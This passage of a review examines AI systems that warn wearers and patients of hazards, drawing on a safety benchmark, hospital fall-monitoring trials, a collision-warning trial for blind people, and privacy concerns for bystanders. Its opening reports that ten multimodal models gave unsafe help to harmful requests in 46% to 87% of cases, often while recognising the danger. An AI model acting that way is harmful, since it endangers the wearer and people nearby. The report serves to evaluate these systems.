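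The ten models often gave unsafe help. When they answered in speech, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to 87% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Several models protected the wearer less well than they protected other people. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave unsafe help in 50% of cases where the wearer would be harmed and 42% of cases where someone else in view would be harmed. For Gemma 4 E4B, answering in text, the figures were 63% and 51%.

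Han and colleagues also tested whether each model understood the danger by asking it what the wearer wanted to do, who could be hurt, how, and with what result. Models often recognised the harm but still helped the wearer.

In this benchmark, the danger comes from the request rather than from events developing in the video, so it doesn't measure anticipation. A model could refuse all 2,902 requests and still fail to warn a wearer who is about to step in front of a bicycle.

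### Trials in hospitals and care facilities

Benchmark scores don't measure whether warnings prevent injuries. Three studies tested automated cameras with patients or care residents, but none used a general-purpose multimodal model or showed a reduction in injuries.

The most encouraging result comes from an Italian hospital, where *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) studied Verso Vision, a system that alerts nurses when a patient moves their legs out of bed, walks away from it, stays too long in the toilet or leaves the room. This is a simple form of anticipation, because getting up comes before many falls. Patients had 5 falls in monitored beds and 15 in unmonitored ones, or 2.8 and 6.7 falls per 1,000 patient-days. After adjusting for differences between patients, monitoring reduced falls by an estimated 79%.

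The 79% estimate is much less certain than it looks. Staff chose who got a monitored bed, and the study recorded only 20 falls. Comparing the two fall rates directly gave a ratio of 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.24, so chance could explain the difference. The team's simplest regression gave the same ratio but a narrower interval, from 0.25 to 0.72. That regression rescaled the standard errors, which seems to have made them about half as large as 20 falls would justify. The 79% estimate used the same rescaling.

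A correct alert may not be enough to prevent a fall. In each of the five falls in monitored beds, the system detected the danger and alerted the nurses, but they couldn't get there in time. The study reports no false positives, but it doesn't count how often nurses came to help someone who would have got up safely. A hospital needs that number to judge the system's effect on nurses' workload.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit on a South Korean cancer ward. The study compared 3,002 admissions before the ward installed cameras with 3,002 similar ones afterwards. Falls dropped from 20 to 17 and falls that caused injury rose from 4 to 6, but neither difference was statistically significant. More of the later patients had a high risk of falling, and the COVID-19 pandemic affected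 the earlier period, so the study can't rule out either a benefit or a harm.

The Korean system had detected 99.7% of falls in a performance test. That is little evidence that it can prevent them, because it mainly recognises people who are already on the floor, squatting or bending over. Lee and colleagues suggest that it should detect earlier signs, such as a patient trying to climb over a bed rail.

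They also cite better results from people who watch patients by video and can speak to them or call a nurse. In one study, falls with injury dropped by 39% in the six months after this kind of monitoring began, although the total number of falls didn't change. Human observers made the judgments in that study. Another hospital reported 59% fewer falls when AI alerts supported the observers. That arrangement may suit multimodal models too, since an observer can dismiss false alarms before they reach a nurse.

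#### How the rate of falls changes the value of an alert

In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) monitored seven residents of a Japanese facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Their system detected falls after they happened. It caught 39 of 74 falls (53%), while the facility's reports included only 21. About 45% of its alerts were correct, which implies 47 false alarms in 261 days of recording, or one every five or six days.

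This is far better than one true alert in 865, partly because the residents fell often, about once every three and a half days of recording. Patients in the Italian hospital's unmonitored beds fell about once every 150 days. If the Japanese system had the same error rates at the Italian hospital, about 2% of its alerts would be true. A developer should therefore estimate the share of true alerts from the accident rate where the device will be used, rather than copy it from a trial with people at higher risk.

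The falls also show the limits of anticipation. Most happened during routine movements, with no obvious trip, slip or collision, and the most common activity was reaching for something. A system that warned whenever a resident reached for something would probably raise many false alarms.

### A trial with blind pedestrians

Blind people have good reason to want better warnings. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* cites a survey of more than 300 blind and visually impaired people, in which 13% reported head injuries at least once a month and 7% reported falling that often.

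The strongest trial evidence comes from a simple device that uses motion. Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021) describes a chest-mounted camera connected to two vibrating wristbands. The device analyses how objects move relative to the wearer and ignores those that aren't on a collision course. The wristband on the same side as the hazard vibrates, or both vibrate if the hazard is straight ahead, so the wearer learns the direction without listening to a message.

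For about a month, 31 people used the device in daily life along with their usual cane or guide dog. It switched at random between giving warnings and only recording hazards, and reviewers counted collisions in the videos without knowing which mode was active. The collision rate was 37% lower with warnings on. Participants had a median of 9.3 contacts per 100 hazards per hour with warnings and 13.8 without.

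This is good evidence that motion-based warnings can change what happens to people, but the trial counted contacts with obstacles, not injuries. Brushing against a hedge and walking into a branch at head height would both count. The trial used a device designed to detect collisions, so the result doesn't apply to a multimodal model that takes several seconds to answer.

The silent mode is worth copying. A developer could run a new monitor silently for part of the time, compare accident rates with and without warnings, and review the recordings to find hazards it missed and warnings nobody needed.

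### Reliance on a device that stays silent

The same trial shows why over-reliance is hard to measure. Participants wore the device in both modes and didn't know when it had stopped giving warnings. If some took silence to mean the path was clear, they may have collided more often in silent mode than they would have with a cane alone. The 37% reduction would then overstate the benefit of adding the device to a cane. Comparing silent mode with periods without the device would show whether this happens.

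The absence of a warning from current models is weak evidence of safety. In EgoPass-Bench, Astra left out at least 152 of the 431 objects that mattered to the wearer. A camera can also miss an accident because of where it points, as happened with one fall in the Japanese facility. A regular signal that the device is working would help the user notice a failed battery or blocked lens, but it wouldn't reveal what the model had missed.

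Not everyone trusts a device too much. In the *GlanceAR* study, one participant said they would still look up frequently while walking. Five of the 11 participants felt safer with the device, three noticed no difference, and three felt less safe, mainly because it distracted them. These are impressions from a small group and don't show whether anyone walked more safely.

### Recording wearers and the people around them

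A monitor has to run continuously to catch a rare hazard, so it also records a great deal of ordinary life. To limit the intrusion, the Korean hospital told patients about the cameras, obtained written consent, recorded no sound, kept cameras out of bathrooms and deleted the video after a day. It also blurred the pictures that nurses saw, and blurred them further when staff closed the curtains for a procedure.

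The Japanese system used a depth camera and processed its images locally, reducing each resident to 18 points on the body. This suits fall detection, but the points don't show that a kettle is about to tip or that a container is sealed. A multimodal model needs more of the image to recognise such hazards, which makes privacy harder to protect.

Smart glasses also record people who never agreed to it. Nine of the 11 *GlanceAR* participants said they would feel uncomfortable seeing someone use the device in public, and one worried that harassers could use it to photograph people secretly. Four preferred a version without a forward-facing camera. A system like EgoMemo could also keep information about bystanders in its captions, graph and stored frames for days after the video is gone.

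Developers should therefore include bystanders in their trials. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a study of work in public places that used observation, interviews, and responses from bystanders. The study involved 18 workers and 209 bystanders, so the device affected nearly 12 bystanders for every person wearing it.
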